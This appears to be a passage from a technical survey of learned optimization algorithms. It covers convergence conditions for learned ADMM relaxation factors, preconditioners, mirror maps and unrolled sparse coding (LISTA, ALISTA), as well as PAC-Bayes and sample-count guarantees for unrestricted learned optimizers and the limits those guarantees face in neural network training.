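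The best value of α depends on the problem. If Q(y) = 0.8y, each iteration of plain ADMM multiplies the error by 0.9, and α = 1.95 improves this to 0.805. But if Q(y) = −0.8y, plain ADMM multiplies the error by 0.1, and α = 1.95 worsens this to −0.755. OSQP, a solver for quadratic programs based on ADMM, uses 1.6 by default.

Lin and colleagues chose to learn the relaxation factor because changing it takes almost no computation. OSQP solves a linear system in every iteration and can reuse one factorization of the system's matrix. Changing the penalty changes the matrix and requires a new factorization, but changing the relaxation factor doesn't. Their network has two hidden layers of 64 units. Every 10 iterations, it takes as input how far the current iterate is from satisfying the optimality conditions and how quickly this error is shrinking. It outputs either one factor for all constraints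 or a separate factor for each. A sigmoid keeps every factor between 1.25 and 1.95.

Their theorem allows both settings to vary during the run, under three conditions:

- The relaxation factors stay above a positive minimum and below a maximum that is less than 2.
- The penalties stay between two positive bounds.
- The relative changes in both settings from one iteration to the next have a finite sum.

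Under these conditions and mild assumptions about the problem, the constraint violation goes to zero and the loss approaches its minimum. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the iterates converge to a particular solution, and they give no convergence rate.

The proof needs the condition on the changes because it measures distance in a norm that depends on the settings. Each iteration brings y closer to a solution in the current norm, but changing the settings changes the norm, which can increase the measured distance. If the relative changes have a finite sum, the combined effect of these increases is bounded, and the guaranteed progress still drives the steps to zero.

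For one shared factor and a fixed penalty, this condition is stricter than necessary. T stays the same throughout, and in a fixed norm every solution y⋆ satisfies

‖yₖ₊₁ − y⋆‖² ≤ ‖yₖ − y⋆‖² − αₖ(2 − αₖ)‖yₖ − T(yₖ)‖²

If the relaxation factor αₖ stays between 1.25 and 1.95, then αₖ(2 − αₖ) is at least 0.0975, so the usual convergence argument works even if αₖ never converges. The argument fails when each constraint has its own relaxation factor, because the suitable norm then changes with the factors.

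Lin and colleagues meet the condition by keeping the factors fixed after 500 iterations. They trained on 160 problems from each of five families and tested on 100 larger problems per family. The table shows the average number of iterations, with run times in seconds in brackets, for the network that outputs one shared factor. In the last two columns, OSQP also adapts the penalty with its own hand-designed rule.

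| Problem family | Fixed penalty, default | Fixed penalty, learned | Adaptive penalty, default | Adaptive penalty, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quadratic programs | 322 (0.80) | 263 (0.65) | 322 (0.81) | 263 (0.66) |
| Portfolio choice | 455 (1.98) | 373 (1.72) | 272 (1.65) | 234 (1.47) |
| LASSO | 203 (1.97) | 173 (1.67) | 176 (3.64) | 176 (3.85) |
| Support vector machines | 654 (6.72) | 547 (6.00) | 346 (7.96) | 341 (7.95) |
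| Control | 1,331 (7.35) | 1,096 (6.04) | 127 (1.52) | 127 (1.55) |

With a fixed penalty, learning modestly reduced the iterations, by 15 to 18 percent in every family, and run times fell too. On the control problems, OSQP's own penalty rule reduced the iterations by about 90 percent, and the learned factor then reduced them almost no further. Fewer iterations don't always save time. ARADMM, a hand-designed method that adapts both settings, needed only 31 iterations on LASSO but took 36 seconds because it factorized the matrix so often.

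In tests on model predictive control problems that differed only in the system's initial state, the network reduced iterations by 18 percent and run time by 17 percent with a fixed penalty. With OSQP's adaptive penalty, using separate factors for each constraint reduced iterations by up to 11 percent, but run time rose slightly because the larger network computation took longer than the iterations it eliminated.

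A designer also has to check that a setting affects only the speed. *Deep FlexQP* describes a solver that replaces hard constraints with penalties for violating them, so it can return an answer even when no point satisfies them all. The solver converges for any fixed positive penalties, but if they are too small, it converges to the wrong point. For example, minimizing ½x² subject to x = 1 gives x = 1. Minimizing ½x² + μ|x − 1| gives the same answer when μ is at least 1, but gives x = 0.5 when μ is 0.5. In the learned version, networks choose these penalties, and the training loss includes the multipliers to encourage large enough values. The convergence theorem covers the solver before learning, while the guarantees for the learned version are PAC-Bayes bounds.

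### Preconditioners and mirror maps

A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − P∇f(xₖ)

The preconditioner P lets the optimizer take long steps in flat directions and short steps in steep ones. If P is symmetric, the smoothness inequality from the first section guarantees that the loss falls whenever all of P's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2/L and the gradient is not zero. But this range rules out the most useful preconditioners. For ½x² + 0.005y², L is 1, so the limit is 2, but the best P multiplies the first entry of the gradient by 1 and the second by 100, which reaches the minimum in one step.

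A preconditioner outside the safe range can fail on problems whose curvature differs from that of the training problems. If the curvature in the flat direction rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the same preconditioner multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 100 × 0.03 = −2 at each step, and the iterates diverge. A learned preconditioner is safer inside a method that adjusts its own step lengths. The conjugate gradient method for linear systems, for example, converges with any fixed, symmetric positive definite preconditioner, so a poor one affects only the speed. Häusner and colleagues cite earlier work on training preconditioners for this method.

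Mirror descent generalizes the preconditioner from a matrix to a curved change of coordinates. It uses a strictly convex function ψ, and the gradient ∇ψ, known as the mirror map, translates an iterate into new coordinates. The gradient step takes place there, and the inverse map translates the result back:

∇ψ(xₖ₊₁) = ∇ψ(xₖ) − α∇f(xₖ)

Mirror descent with ψ(x) = ½‖x‖² is ordinary gradient descent. In *Data-Driven Mirror Descent with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) learn ψ with a network that is convex for any weights. The gradient of this network has no formula for its inverse, so a second network approximates the inverse.

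This approximation weakens the convergence guarantee. Suppose that applying the mirror map and then the approximate inverse always shifts a point by 0.01. At a minimizer the gradient is zero, so the update should leave the iterate in place, but it moves it by 0.01. Tan and colleagues derived a worst-case bound that accounts for the inexact inverse, but Häusner and colleagues point out that this bound does not guarantee convergence in general.

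### Unrolled sparse coding

The oldest of these designs trains whole matrices inside a known formula. For the LASSO problem of recovering a sparse vector x from measurements d, the standard method, ISTA, repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = η(xₖ − (1/L)Aᵀ(Axₖ − d))

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA and η moves every entry toward zero by λ/L, stopping at zero. Collecting the terms gives η(Wd + Vxₖ) with W = Aᵀ/L and V = I − AᵀA/L, where I is the identity matrix. This has the form of a neural network layer. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, fixed the number of steps and trained W, V and the amount of shrinkage as network weights. Their method, LISTA (learned ISTA), began the line of work known as algorithm unrolling.

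Nothing in LISTA's training keeps W and V consistent with each other. In 2018, Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that they must become consistent if the network is to recover every sufficiently sparse vector from noiseless measurements. Suppose each step has its own bounded matrices Wₖ and Vₖ and its own shrinkage θₖ. If the iterates converge to the true vector uniformly over all such vectors, then as k grows

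Vₖ − (I − WₖA) → 0 and θₖ → 0

Vectors with a single nonzero entry c > 0 show why. Let Mₖ = WₖA + Vₖ. Late in the run the iterate is close to the true vector, so the step must approximately return the vector it receives. For the nonzero entry this means that mc − θₖ ≈ c, where m is the matching diagonal entry of Mₖ. This has to hold for both c = 1 and c = 2 with the same m and θₖ, so m must approach 1 and θₖ must approach 0. The other entries of the vector must stay near zero, so the off-diagonal entries of Mₖ must also approach 0. Mₖ therefore approaches the identity matrix.

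The shrinkage goes to zero here because the goal is to recover the true vector. ISTA keeps the shrinkage constant to reach the LASSO solution, which differs from the true vector because the LASSO penalty makes the entries too small.

Building the relation between the matrices into the network removes V and leaves the step

xₖ₊₁ = η(xₖ + Wₖ(d − Axₖ))

With 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, using separate matrices for each step would require training 375,000 entries per step in LISTA and 125,000 in this version. ALISTA, published in 2019, computes a single W from A before training and learns only a step size and a shrinkage value for each step. It provably converges at a linear rate when the vectors are sparse enough and these two numbers are suitably chosen. Training may not find such values, and new problems may be less sparse than the theorem assumes. In the experiment by Heaton and colleagues,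 ALISTA without a safeguard diverged on less sparse problems.

### A form that every convergent rule can take

Liu and colleagues looked for a similar structure in learned rules for general convex problems. They write the update as xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − dₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)), where dₖ can be any differentiable function whose derivatives are bounded. They then assume the two conditions from the first section. The update at a minimizer must vanish as k grows, and the iterates must converge to some minimizer x⋆. For a smooth convex f, they prove that every step of such a rule can be written as

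dₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)) = Pₖ∇f(xₖ) + bₖ

where the matrices Pₖ are bounded and the bias bₖ goes to zero.

The proof compares the update at the current iterate with the update at the minimizer, where the gradient is zero. By the mean value theorem, there are bounded matrices Jₖ and Pₖ with

dₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)) − dₖ(x⋆, 0) = Jₖ(xₖ − x⋆) + Pₖ∇f(xₖ)

Moving dₖ(x⋆, 0) to the right-hand side gives the required form, with bₖ = Jₖ(xₖ − x⋆) + dₖ(x⋆, 0). The first term of bₖ tends to zero because the iterates converge, and the second tends to zero by the assumption about minimizers.

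This form is necessary for convergence but not sufficient, as Liu and colleagues state. Gradient descent on x² with a step size of 1.25 has this form, with P = 1.25 and no bias, and it diverges. A rule with P = 0 and no bias never moves. The theorem also does not require a convergent rule to use the gradient in any particular way. If the iterates converge, the updates dₖ go to zero, so setting Pₖ = 0 and bₖ = dₖ always satisfies the statement.

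The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. Liu and colleagues extended the form to losses with kinks and added momentum, then tested which parts were worth learning. When they trained the bias terms, these shrank to a small value within about 10 steps but did not reach zero. Fixing them at zero gave better results. The final design learns two numbers per coordinate at each step, a step size p and a momentum factor a:

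xₖ₊₁ = prox(yₖ − p∇f(yₖ))

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + a(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The prox operation handles the part of the loss with kinks, and for LASSO it is the shrinkage step. A small recurrent network, the same size as the one from 2016, outputs p and a. If the iterates have stopped at a minimizer, the next update leaves them there for any positive p, so the constant push of 0.01 from the first section could not occur. But this ensures only that the iterates stay at a minimizer once they have stopped there, and no theorem shows that the trained rule will reach one.

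Liu and colleagues trained the rule on 32,000 randomly generated problems and tested it on real data. On LASSO problems made from natural images, it converged to the limit of machine precision. Two unrestricted learned optimizers, including the one from 2016, had difficulty getting within 1 percent of the lowest loss. On logistic regression with synthetic data, the structured rule converged within 10 steps, almost 100 times faster than FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA. The unrestricted optimizers did not converge. On real logistic regression datasets, the structured rule needed up to 100 steps but was more than 10 times faster than FISTA. These results suggest the structure prevents much of the overfitting seen in unrestricted rules, although they cover only two types of convex problem.

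### Comparison of the designs

| What is learned | What is proven | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The solver's own convergence and rate | Still converges, but a poor start costs extra steps |
| Early step sizes, then a constant one | Asymptotic convergence, if the constant is in the proven range | Still converges, but early steps may move the iterate far away |
| Step sizes and momentum with a certificate | A bound after K steps for a whole class of functions | The bound holds for any problem in the class |
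| ADMM relaxation factors | The loss and constraint violation converge, with no rate | Still converges, but the time savings may disappear |
| Preconditioner in gradient descent | The loss falls if the eigenvalues are between 0 and 2/L | Outside that range, may diverge if the curvature changes |
| Mirror map with an approximate inverse | A worst-case bound that does not ensure convergence in general | No general guarantee of convergence |
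| LISTA's matrices and shrinkage | No convergence guarantee for the trained network | May fail |
| ALISTA's two numbers per step | Linear convergence for suitable values and sparse enough vectors | Diverged in one test without a safeguard |
| Step size and momentum for each coordinate (Liu and colleagues) | The update vanishes at a minimizer, but convergence is unproven | Converged in tests on real data |

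## Probabilistic guarantees for unrestricted learned optimizers

The designs so far restrict a learned optimizer, either by rejecting some of its steps or by limiting their form. In *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, Sucker and Ochs (2024) argue that restrictions tight enough for a classical proof also limit performance to near that of a hand-designed method. They leave the update rule free and observe the optimizer on sample problems instead. If its runs there have properties that imply convergence, they use a statistical argument to show how often its runs on new problems will have them too.

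### Counting the failures of a fixed optimizer

Suppose we fix an optimizer, then draw 250 independent problems, and it succeeds on all of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰. At p = 1.2 percent, this is just under 5 percent, so the failure rate is below 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Häusner and colleagues use this kind of count to put an upper bound on how often a new problem violates the assumptions of their theorem.

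Success can be anything measurable in a run, such as a loss below some threshold after 50 steps. The count also works for any update rule, however erratic. But it must use problems that weren't used in training, because an optimizer with enough parameters could memorize the solutions to the training problems and fail on every other problem.

### The terms of the PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound corrects the count for training. It applies to an optimizer that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q, which training produces. It compares Q with another distribution P, the prior, which must not depend on the problems in the count. The form that Sucker and Ochs use says that, with confidence 1 − ε,

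failure rate ≤ Φ(F + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/ε))/λ), where Φ(p) = (1 − e^(−λp/N))/(1 − e^(−λ/N))

- N is the number of training problems.
- F is the failure rate on those problems, averaged over weights drawn from Q.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as Q moves away from P.
- ln(1/ε) is the price of confidence, about 3 for 95 percent.
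- λ is a positive number that the designer sets in advance.

The function Φ converts the sum into a bound on a probability. The bound holds for every Q at once, so Q can depend on the training problems.

The table shows the limit when the optimizer never fails in training, at 95 percent confidence and with λ = 10N.

| KL(Q‖P) | 250 problems | 2,500 problems | 25,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
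| 20 | 8.8% | 0.92% | 0.092% |
| 100 | 34% | 4.0% | 0.41% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 33% | 3.9% |

A divergence of zero gives the same 1.2 percent as the simple count. A large λ suits an optimizer that never fails, but it makes any failure raise the limit more. With 5 failures in 250 problems and no divergence, the limit is 19 percent for λ = 10N and 5 percent for λ = N.

If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ². If training moves each of 1,000 weights by 0.1, the divergence is 500 for σ = 0.1 and 20 for σ = 0.5. A larger σ makes the bound tighter, but the optimizer then has to perform well with noisier weights.

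A good prior reduces the divergence because training needs to change it less. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* describes fitting the prior to a separate part of the data. The framework also uses the prior to preserve essential properties of the algorithm during training, which lets the designer trade some of the convergence guarantee for speed.

When sample problems are easy to generate, a designer can avoid the divergence term by drawing a fresh set after training and counting failures on it. The resulting guarantee also applies to the trained weights themselves, while the PAC-Bayes bound applies to weights drawn randomly around them. However, PAC-Bayes requires no held-out problems, and training can minimize its bound directly.

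### Conditions that imply convergence

Convergence is a property of an infinite run, so nobody can count how often it happens in finite ones. Sucker and Ochs count runs that meet conditions from which convergence follows. They take these from a theorem that Attouch and colleagues published in 2013. For some positive constants a and b, every step must satisfy

f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − a‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖² (sufficient decrease)

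‖∇f(xₖ₊₁)‖ ≤ b‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ (relative error)

and the iterates must stay in a bounded region. Where the loss has kinks, a subgradient takes the place of the gradient, and the theorem concerns critical points, which extend the idea of a stationary point to such losses.

Gradient descent with a step size α below 2/L on an L-smooth function meets the first two conditions with a = 1/α − L/2 and b = 1/α + L. For x² with α = 0.25, a is 3 and b is 6.

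The argument from the conditions to convergence has four steps:

1. The loss has a lowest value, so the total decrease is finite. By sufficient decrease, the squared step lengths have a finite sum, and the steps shrink to zero.
2. By the relative-error condition, the gradients shrink to zero as well.
3. The iterates stay bounded, so some subsequence converges, and its limit is a critical point.
4. The loss has the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property, which makes the total length of the path finite, so the whole sequence converges to that point.

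The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property means that, near a critical point, rescaling the values of the loss can make it sharp. For example, x² flattens out near 0, but its square root, |x|, has a slope of magnitude 1 right up to the minimum. Without such a property, even gradient descent on a very smooth function can keep moving among critical points forever without converging to one. Sucker and Ochs note that most functions used in practice have the property.

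Sufficient decrease alone is not enough, as shown by the rule from the first section that halves x and then subtracts 0.01. On x² from a start at −8, the rule satisfies sufficient decrease with a = 3 at every step, yet it converges to −0.02 instead of 0. The relative-error condition excludes this rule because the gradient's magnitude levels off at 0.04 while the steps shrink to zero. The smallest workable b therefore rises from 2 at the first step to about 5,300 at the twentieth, and no fixed b is large enough for every step.

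Their main theorem puts the two parts together. Every run that meets the conditions converges, so the probability of convergence is at least the probability of meeting them. The PAC-Bayes bound then limits how often a new problem's run fails to meet them. For many training problems and a suitable λ, the result is approximately

probability of convergence ≥ observed rate − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/ε))/λ

where the observed rate is the share of training runs that meet the conditions. (A remark in the paper prints the last term with a plus sign, but the theorem itself requires a minus.) The argument needs only a process whose next state depends on its current one, so Sucker and Ochs expect it to suit other sequential models too.

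The theorem allows the conditions to fail on some problems, but it doesn't cover convergent runs that violate them. For example, momentum methods often let the loss rise briefly on the way to a minimum. On |x|, a rule that halves x at each step converges to 0, but the slope stays at 1 while the steps shrink, so the run violates the relative-error condition.

### What Sucker and Ochs measured

One of the two families of test problems consisted of minimizing quadratic functions of 200 variables, with curvature that varied from problem to problem. A neural network chose both the direction and the length of each step, without any constraint. The learned optimizer was clearly faster than heavy ball, a momentum method with the best possible worst-case rate for this family. The bound guaranteed convergence on about 75 percent of problems.

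The other task was to train a neural network with 351 parameters to fit a curve to 50 noisy points. Each problem had its own points, generated from a random polynomial of degree 5. The training loss is nonconvex and has kinks. The learned optimizer reduced it faster than Adam, whose step size Sucker and Ochs had tuned over 100 values. The bound guaranteed convergence on about 92 percent of problems.

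The lowest loss on the quadratics is known to be zero, so they could also check the final loss, and they counted a run as converged when it fell below 10⁻¹⁶. Many more runs converged than met the conditions, so the 75 percent figure understates how reliable the optimizer was. Heavy ball is slower but provably converges on every problem in the family.

Sucker and Ochs qualify the word "guaranteed" because they could check only finitely many steps, 500 for the quadratics. In a finite run, the relative-error condition always holds if b can be chosen afterward, since the largest gradient divided by the smallest step is large enough. If a can be as small as necessary, sufficient decrease only requires the loss to fall at every step. The halving rule that starts at −8 would therefore pass. If it started at 8, it would pass a check of nine steps but fail a check of ten, because the tenth step moves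 the iterate away from 0 on the other side.

Fixing a and b before the run would give the finite check more content. Adding up the decreases over T steps shows that at least one of the new iterates then has a gradient no longer than

b √((f(x₀) − f_low)/(aT))

where f_low is a lower bound on the loss. Making this limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

Sucker and Ochs consider measuring the final gradient directly, but the gradient can be small far from any critical point, and on |x| it stays large however close the iterate is to the minimum. They also report that training an optimizer to meet the conditions on most problems is difficult and slow. The decrease condition doesn't suit minibatch training, where the loss fluctuates from step to step.

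### Bounds for a fixed number of steps

Sambharya and Stellato avoid the problem of infinite runs by asking only what an optimizer achieves in a given number of steps. Their PAC-Bayes bound for learned optimizers, due to McAllester, has the form

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ))/N

Here q is the failure rate in training, p is the failure rate on new problems and 1 − δ is the confidence. The limit on p is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. If 10 percent of 50,000 training problems fail, the divergence is 1,000 and δ is 0.0001, the limit is 17.1 percent. Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut, has a simpler formula but gives a looser limit of 20.1 percent.

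For hand-designed solvers, the gap between worst-case and statistical bounds can be even wider than in the deblurring test from the first section. By the best available worst-case estimate, a solver tracking a moving vehicle from noisy position measurements could need 64 million steps to bring the fixed-point residual below 0.01. Sambharya and Stellato showed from 1,000 samples that 90 percent of problems need at most 154 steps, and the observed number was 144. The bounds were looser for rare cases. In a quadcopter control task, 99 percent of test problems reached a residual of 0.001 within 6,370 steps, but the bound was 19,364. With 100 samples, the method could not bound the number of steps needed to solve 99 percent of problems.

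The learned optimizers were trained on the bound itself. Minimizing it directly tended to shrink the divergence to almost zero, which left the weights close to the prior and the optimizer performing poorly. An added term therefore keeps the right-hand side of the bound near a chosen target.

Their sparse coding test used 256 measurements of a signal with 512 entries, about 10 percent of them nonzero. Besides LISTA and ALISTA, they tested TiLISTA, which trains a single matrix that all steps share, and GLISTA, which adds a few trained gates to ALISTA. The table gives the median error in decibels after 10 steps. A drop of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller.

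| Method | Trained weights | Measured error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | None | −0.4 | None |
| FISTA | None | −1.8 | None |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | −2.0 | −1 |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −36.1 | −34 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −33.5 | −31 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −43.6 | −42 |

The guarantees for the last three methods are close to their actual performance. LISTA did badly, which Sambharya and Stellato attribute to its millions of weights, which made the divergence term large and hard to optimize. But TiLISTA did well with over 100,000 weights, so the number of weights doesn't fully explain the result. TiLISTA's prior was centered on the matrix that ALISTA computes in advance, which was already a good choice. LISTA's prior was centered on ISTA, and the trained optimizer ended up only slightly better than FISTA.

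They also applied the bound to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which trains a neural network's initial weights so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task. Each task was to fit a sine wave from five points. After 10 steps, the bound guaranteed that the fitted curve would stay within 1 of the true one in 87 percent of tasks. A network with ordinary pretraining came that close in about 33 percent. However, the limit on the failure rate never fell below 5 percent, so the bound gave no guarantee covering 95 percent of tasks.

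When the underlying solver has its own convergence proof, its worst-case rate can bring the failure rate to zero, which a statistical bound alone can never do. Sambharya and Stellato bound how far the network's starting point can be from a solution and use whichever of the two guarantees is better at each step. In a test of learned starting points for gradient descent, 80 percent of problems reached a residual of 0.001 within 173 steps, compared with a bound of 210. Starting from zero took 529 steps.

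### A worst-case recursion with statistical errors

Häusner and colleagues combine the two kinds of reasoning in a single bound. Their method solves problems whose variables fall into two blocks, x and z. Alternating minimization finds the best x for the current z, then the best z for that x, and repeats. Each subproblem usually needs its own iterative solver. The method replaces that solver with a neural network, which gives an approximate answer in one pass.

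Let Δₖ be the total amount by which the two answers in iteration k leave the loss above what exact answers would have given. For convex losses that grow at least quadratically away from their minimizers, the gap to the lowest loss after K iterations is at most

ρᴷΦ₀ + ((1 + α)/α)(ρᴷ⁻¹Δ₁ + ρᴷ⁻²Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

Φ₀ depends on the starting point, ρ is a factor below 1, and α is a constant that can be chosen to minimize the bound. A larger α lowers the multiplier in front of the errors but brings ρ closer to 1. For matrix completion, the estimated values are ρ = 0.79 and (1 + α)/α = 8.2, so an error in the first of eight iterations adds about a fifth as much to the bound as the same error in the last. The networks can therefore be less accurate in early iterations if they become accurate later.

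If the errors shrink exponentially, the method converges linearly. If they level off at some value Δ, then with these constants the bound levels off at about 39Δ. The learned scheme stalled after step 14, which fits this pattern because it kept reusing the last trained network.

The recursion holds for each problem, but the errors on a new problem are unknown. Häusner and colleagues bound the average of these errors with a PAC-Bayes argument. Their prior is a random walk in which each iteration's network weights are those of the previous iteration plus noise, so the divergence from the prior depends on how far the weights move between iterations. To keep these movements small, they train each network only on its own subproblem and initialize it with the weights from the previous iteration.

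The learned scheme reached the accuracy of the hand-designed baseline 5 times faster on matrix completion and 13 times faster on CT reconstruction. After all the networks were trained further together, the CT scheme took 0.54 seconds to reach a result that took the baseline 16 seconds. On matrix completion, the learned scheme was 2.2 times faster than a tuned version of ADMM, which was a stronger competitor than the baseline.

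The statistical part of the bound was much weaker than these results. For CT, the networks had 3.4 million parameters and 2,000 training images. The bound could be nontrivial only with noise of at least 0.73 per weight, which destroyed the networks. With noise small enough to leave them intact, the divergence exceeded 10 billion. The images also came from only nine patients, so they were not the independent samples that the theorem requires.

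For matrix completion, which needed only 808 parameters, the bound on the weighted sum of errors was 0.218. The trivial bound was 0.375, and the value in tests was about 0.017. The multiplier and the starting term made the bound on the final gap useless, at 3.13 compared with a measured gap of 0.005. Penalizing weight movement tightened the bound on the errors. A mild penalty also made the optimizer more accurate. A penalty ten times stronger lowered the bound to 0.095 but left a final gap about seven times larger. All of these figures use estimated constants, so they are not certified.

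### Bounds on very small errors

*Deep FlexQP* raises a different objection, about how a bound scores performance. One earlier method scores a run by its final distance to the solution as a fraction of the starting distance, capped at 1. Good solvers score close to 0, but the bound allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 training problems, scores of 0 on all of them and no divergence, a 95 percent bound on the average score is still 0.006. Certifying an average of one millionth would take about 3 million problems. In a test on LASSO, the bound for the learned solver was worse than the measured performance of solvers without learning.

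The proposed remedy is to score the logarithm of the residual. If r is the final residual and r⋆ the residual of a reference solution, the score is

1 − ln r / ln r⋆, cut off at 0 and 1

Suppose r⋆ is 10⁻¹⁰. A final residual of 10⁻⁵ scores 0.5, one of 10⁻⁸ scores 0.2, and each further digit of accuracy lowers the score by 0.1. An upper bound of 0.3 on the average score therefore corresponds to about seven digits of accuracy on average. A moderate number of samples is enough to establish this bound. On 1,000 LASSO test problems, training on this score gave a much more informative guarantee.

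But the logarithmic score changes what the bound guarantees. An average score of 0.3 could come from seven digits on every problem, or from ten digits on 70 percent of problems and complete failure on the rest. Residuals of 1 and of a million get the same score. Someone who cares most about rare failures would do better to count them, as Sambharya and Stellato do.

### Whether safeguards cost performance

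Sucker and Ochs support their complaint about safeguards with an intuitive argument. Their experiments compare the learned optimizer with heavy ball and Adam, but not with a safeguarded version of itself. Results from other experiments are mixed and depend on the type of restriction.

A test with a fallback adds little overhead when the learned rule is good. On familiar LASSO problems, Heaton and colleagues' safeguard never activated and added only the computation for the test. A limit built into the update can even help, as it did for Banert and colleagues' network. The complaint that safeguards slow optimizers down is more convincing on nonconvex problems, since the residual test made Vítků and colleagues' optimizer much slower early in training.

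Restricting step sizes can also rule out useful values. Häusner and colleagues' network for matrix completion learned step sizes of 2.35 to 2.5, while the classical proof requires values below 2. A design that forced every step size into the proven range would have excluded these values, but one that returns to that range after a fixed number of steps would allow them until then.

Statistical guarantees have a similar drawback. The divergence term penalizes weights that are far from the prior, so when the prior is a hand-designed method, the term pulls the learned optimizer back toward that method. LISTA's result in the sparse coding test seems to be an example. Allowing a larger divergence would constrain the optimizer less but weaken the guarantee. If enough fresh problems are available, measuring failures on them after training avoids this trade-off.

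### When the problems change

A statistical bound covers only the distribution that produced the samples, not every problem in a stated class as a safeguard's theorem does. Sucker and Ochs call this limitation the main drawback of statistical guarantees.

A small shift in the mix of problems can raise an optimizer's failure rate only by a limited amount. If an optimizer fails on at most 1.2 percent of familiar problems and one problem in 20 is of an entirely new kind, its overall failure rate can rise to about 6.1 percent. If no problem becomes more than three times as likely, the failure rate at most triples. Calculating these limits requires knowing the size of the shift, which can't be determined from the training problems. Counting failures on familiar problems would not have shown that ALISTA without a safeguard diverges on less sparse signals.

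An optimizer can also cause a distribution shift itself. *Deep FlexQP* reports using its learned solver inside sequential quadratic programming, which solves a nonlinear problem as a series of quadratic ones, each built at the point the previous one reached. This made trajectory planning 4 to 16 times faster than with the standard solver OSQP. However, the training problems came from runs that used OSQP. When the learned solver takes over, its answers determine the later problems, so those problems are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution.

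Safe-L2O's theorem covers only convex problems and does not bound the accuracy after ten steps. Counting failed runs can give such a bound for any optimizer whose runs can be observed.

A designer can combine a safeguard with a probabilistic guarantee by running the safeguarded optimizer on sample problems and counting how often it is accurate enough after ten steps. If the problems later change, the guarantee based on that count no longer applies, but the convergence proof still holds for problems in the class it covers. The safeguard can also use a residual test to reject a bad step as soon as the learned rule produces it, whereas a 75 percent bound on the success rate doesn't identify which runs will fail.

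## What the guarantees cover when the task is training a neural network

Training a neural network means choosing its weights x to minimize an average loss

f(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))/n

where each fᵢ is the loss on one minibatch of the dataset. The proofs for safeguards and restricted designs variously assume that f is convex, that it is smooth with a known constant L, that the optimizer can compute exact gradients, and that a guard can evaluate the loss cheaply. Network training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree.

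### Convexity and smoothness

On a nonconvex loss, these proofs can guarantee at most a stationary point. The loss guard and the deviations with finite energy still drive the gradient to zero if the loss is smooth. Safe-L2O's theorem does not apply, because it requires steps that never move two points farther apart, and a gradient step on a nonconvex function can do so. On −½x², for example, a step of size s multiplies every distance by 1 + s.

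The stationary point may be a saddle. The function x² + (y² − 1)² has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where it equals 0, and a saddle at (0, 0), where it equals 1. Gradient descent started on the line y = 0 stays on it and, with a small enough step size, converges to the saddle. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that neither SGD nor Adam can be relied on to reach a global minimizer when training deep networks.

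Many networks have no smoothness constant either. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of 0 and its input, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient of the loss can jump too. The constant can also be missing when the activations are smooth, as in a network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − 1)². At the minimum a = b = 1, the largest curvature is 2, which limits the step size to 1. At another minimum, a = 0.1 and b = 10, the curvature is about 100 and the limit is 0.02. Larger values of b lower the limit further, so no single L covers all weights.

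In practice, people try several step sizes and keep the best. This shows that the chosen step size worked, but not that it meets the condition in a theorem. Step sizes that shrink to zero eventually fall below 2/L for any finite L, so a proof can use them without specifying L, though it must still assume that a finite L exists.

### Gradients from minibatches

An optimizer that uses one minibatch at a time keeps moving even at a minimum. For example, the minibatch losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)² have gradients of −1 and 1 at x = 0, where their average has its minimum. If SGD alternates between the two losses with a step size of 0.5, it ends up jumping between 1/3 and −1/3. With a step size of 0.1, it jumps between about 0.05 and −0.05.

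The smoothness inequality gives a similar result for randomly drawn minibatches. Suppose the gradients are correct on average, their variance is at most σ², and the step size α is at most 1/L. Then the expected squared gradient, averaged over K steps, is at most

2(f(x₀) − f_low)/(αK) + αLσ²

where f_low is a lower bound on the loss. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. Choosing α in proportion to 1/√K shrinks both, but then making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

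Martin and Furieri extend their deviation method to this setting. The optimizer goes through the n minibatches in a fixed order, again and again. In pass k, the step on minibatch i is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₖ(∇fᵢ(xₜ) + vₜ)

where vₜ is the learned term. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Every fᵢ is smooth, and the total loss has a lower bound.
- No minibatch gradient is longer than A + B‖∇f(x)‖, for some constants A and B.
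- The step sizes ηₖ are positive and have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The learned term is no longer than ηₖ(C + D‖∇f(xₜ)‖), for some constants C and D.

Step sizes of 1/k meet the conditions because their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. Step sizes of 1/k² have a finite sum, so the optimizer could stop short of a stationary point. With 1/√k, the sum of the squares is infinite, and the proof can no longer bound the accumulated errors.

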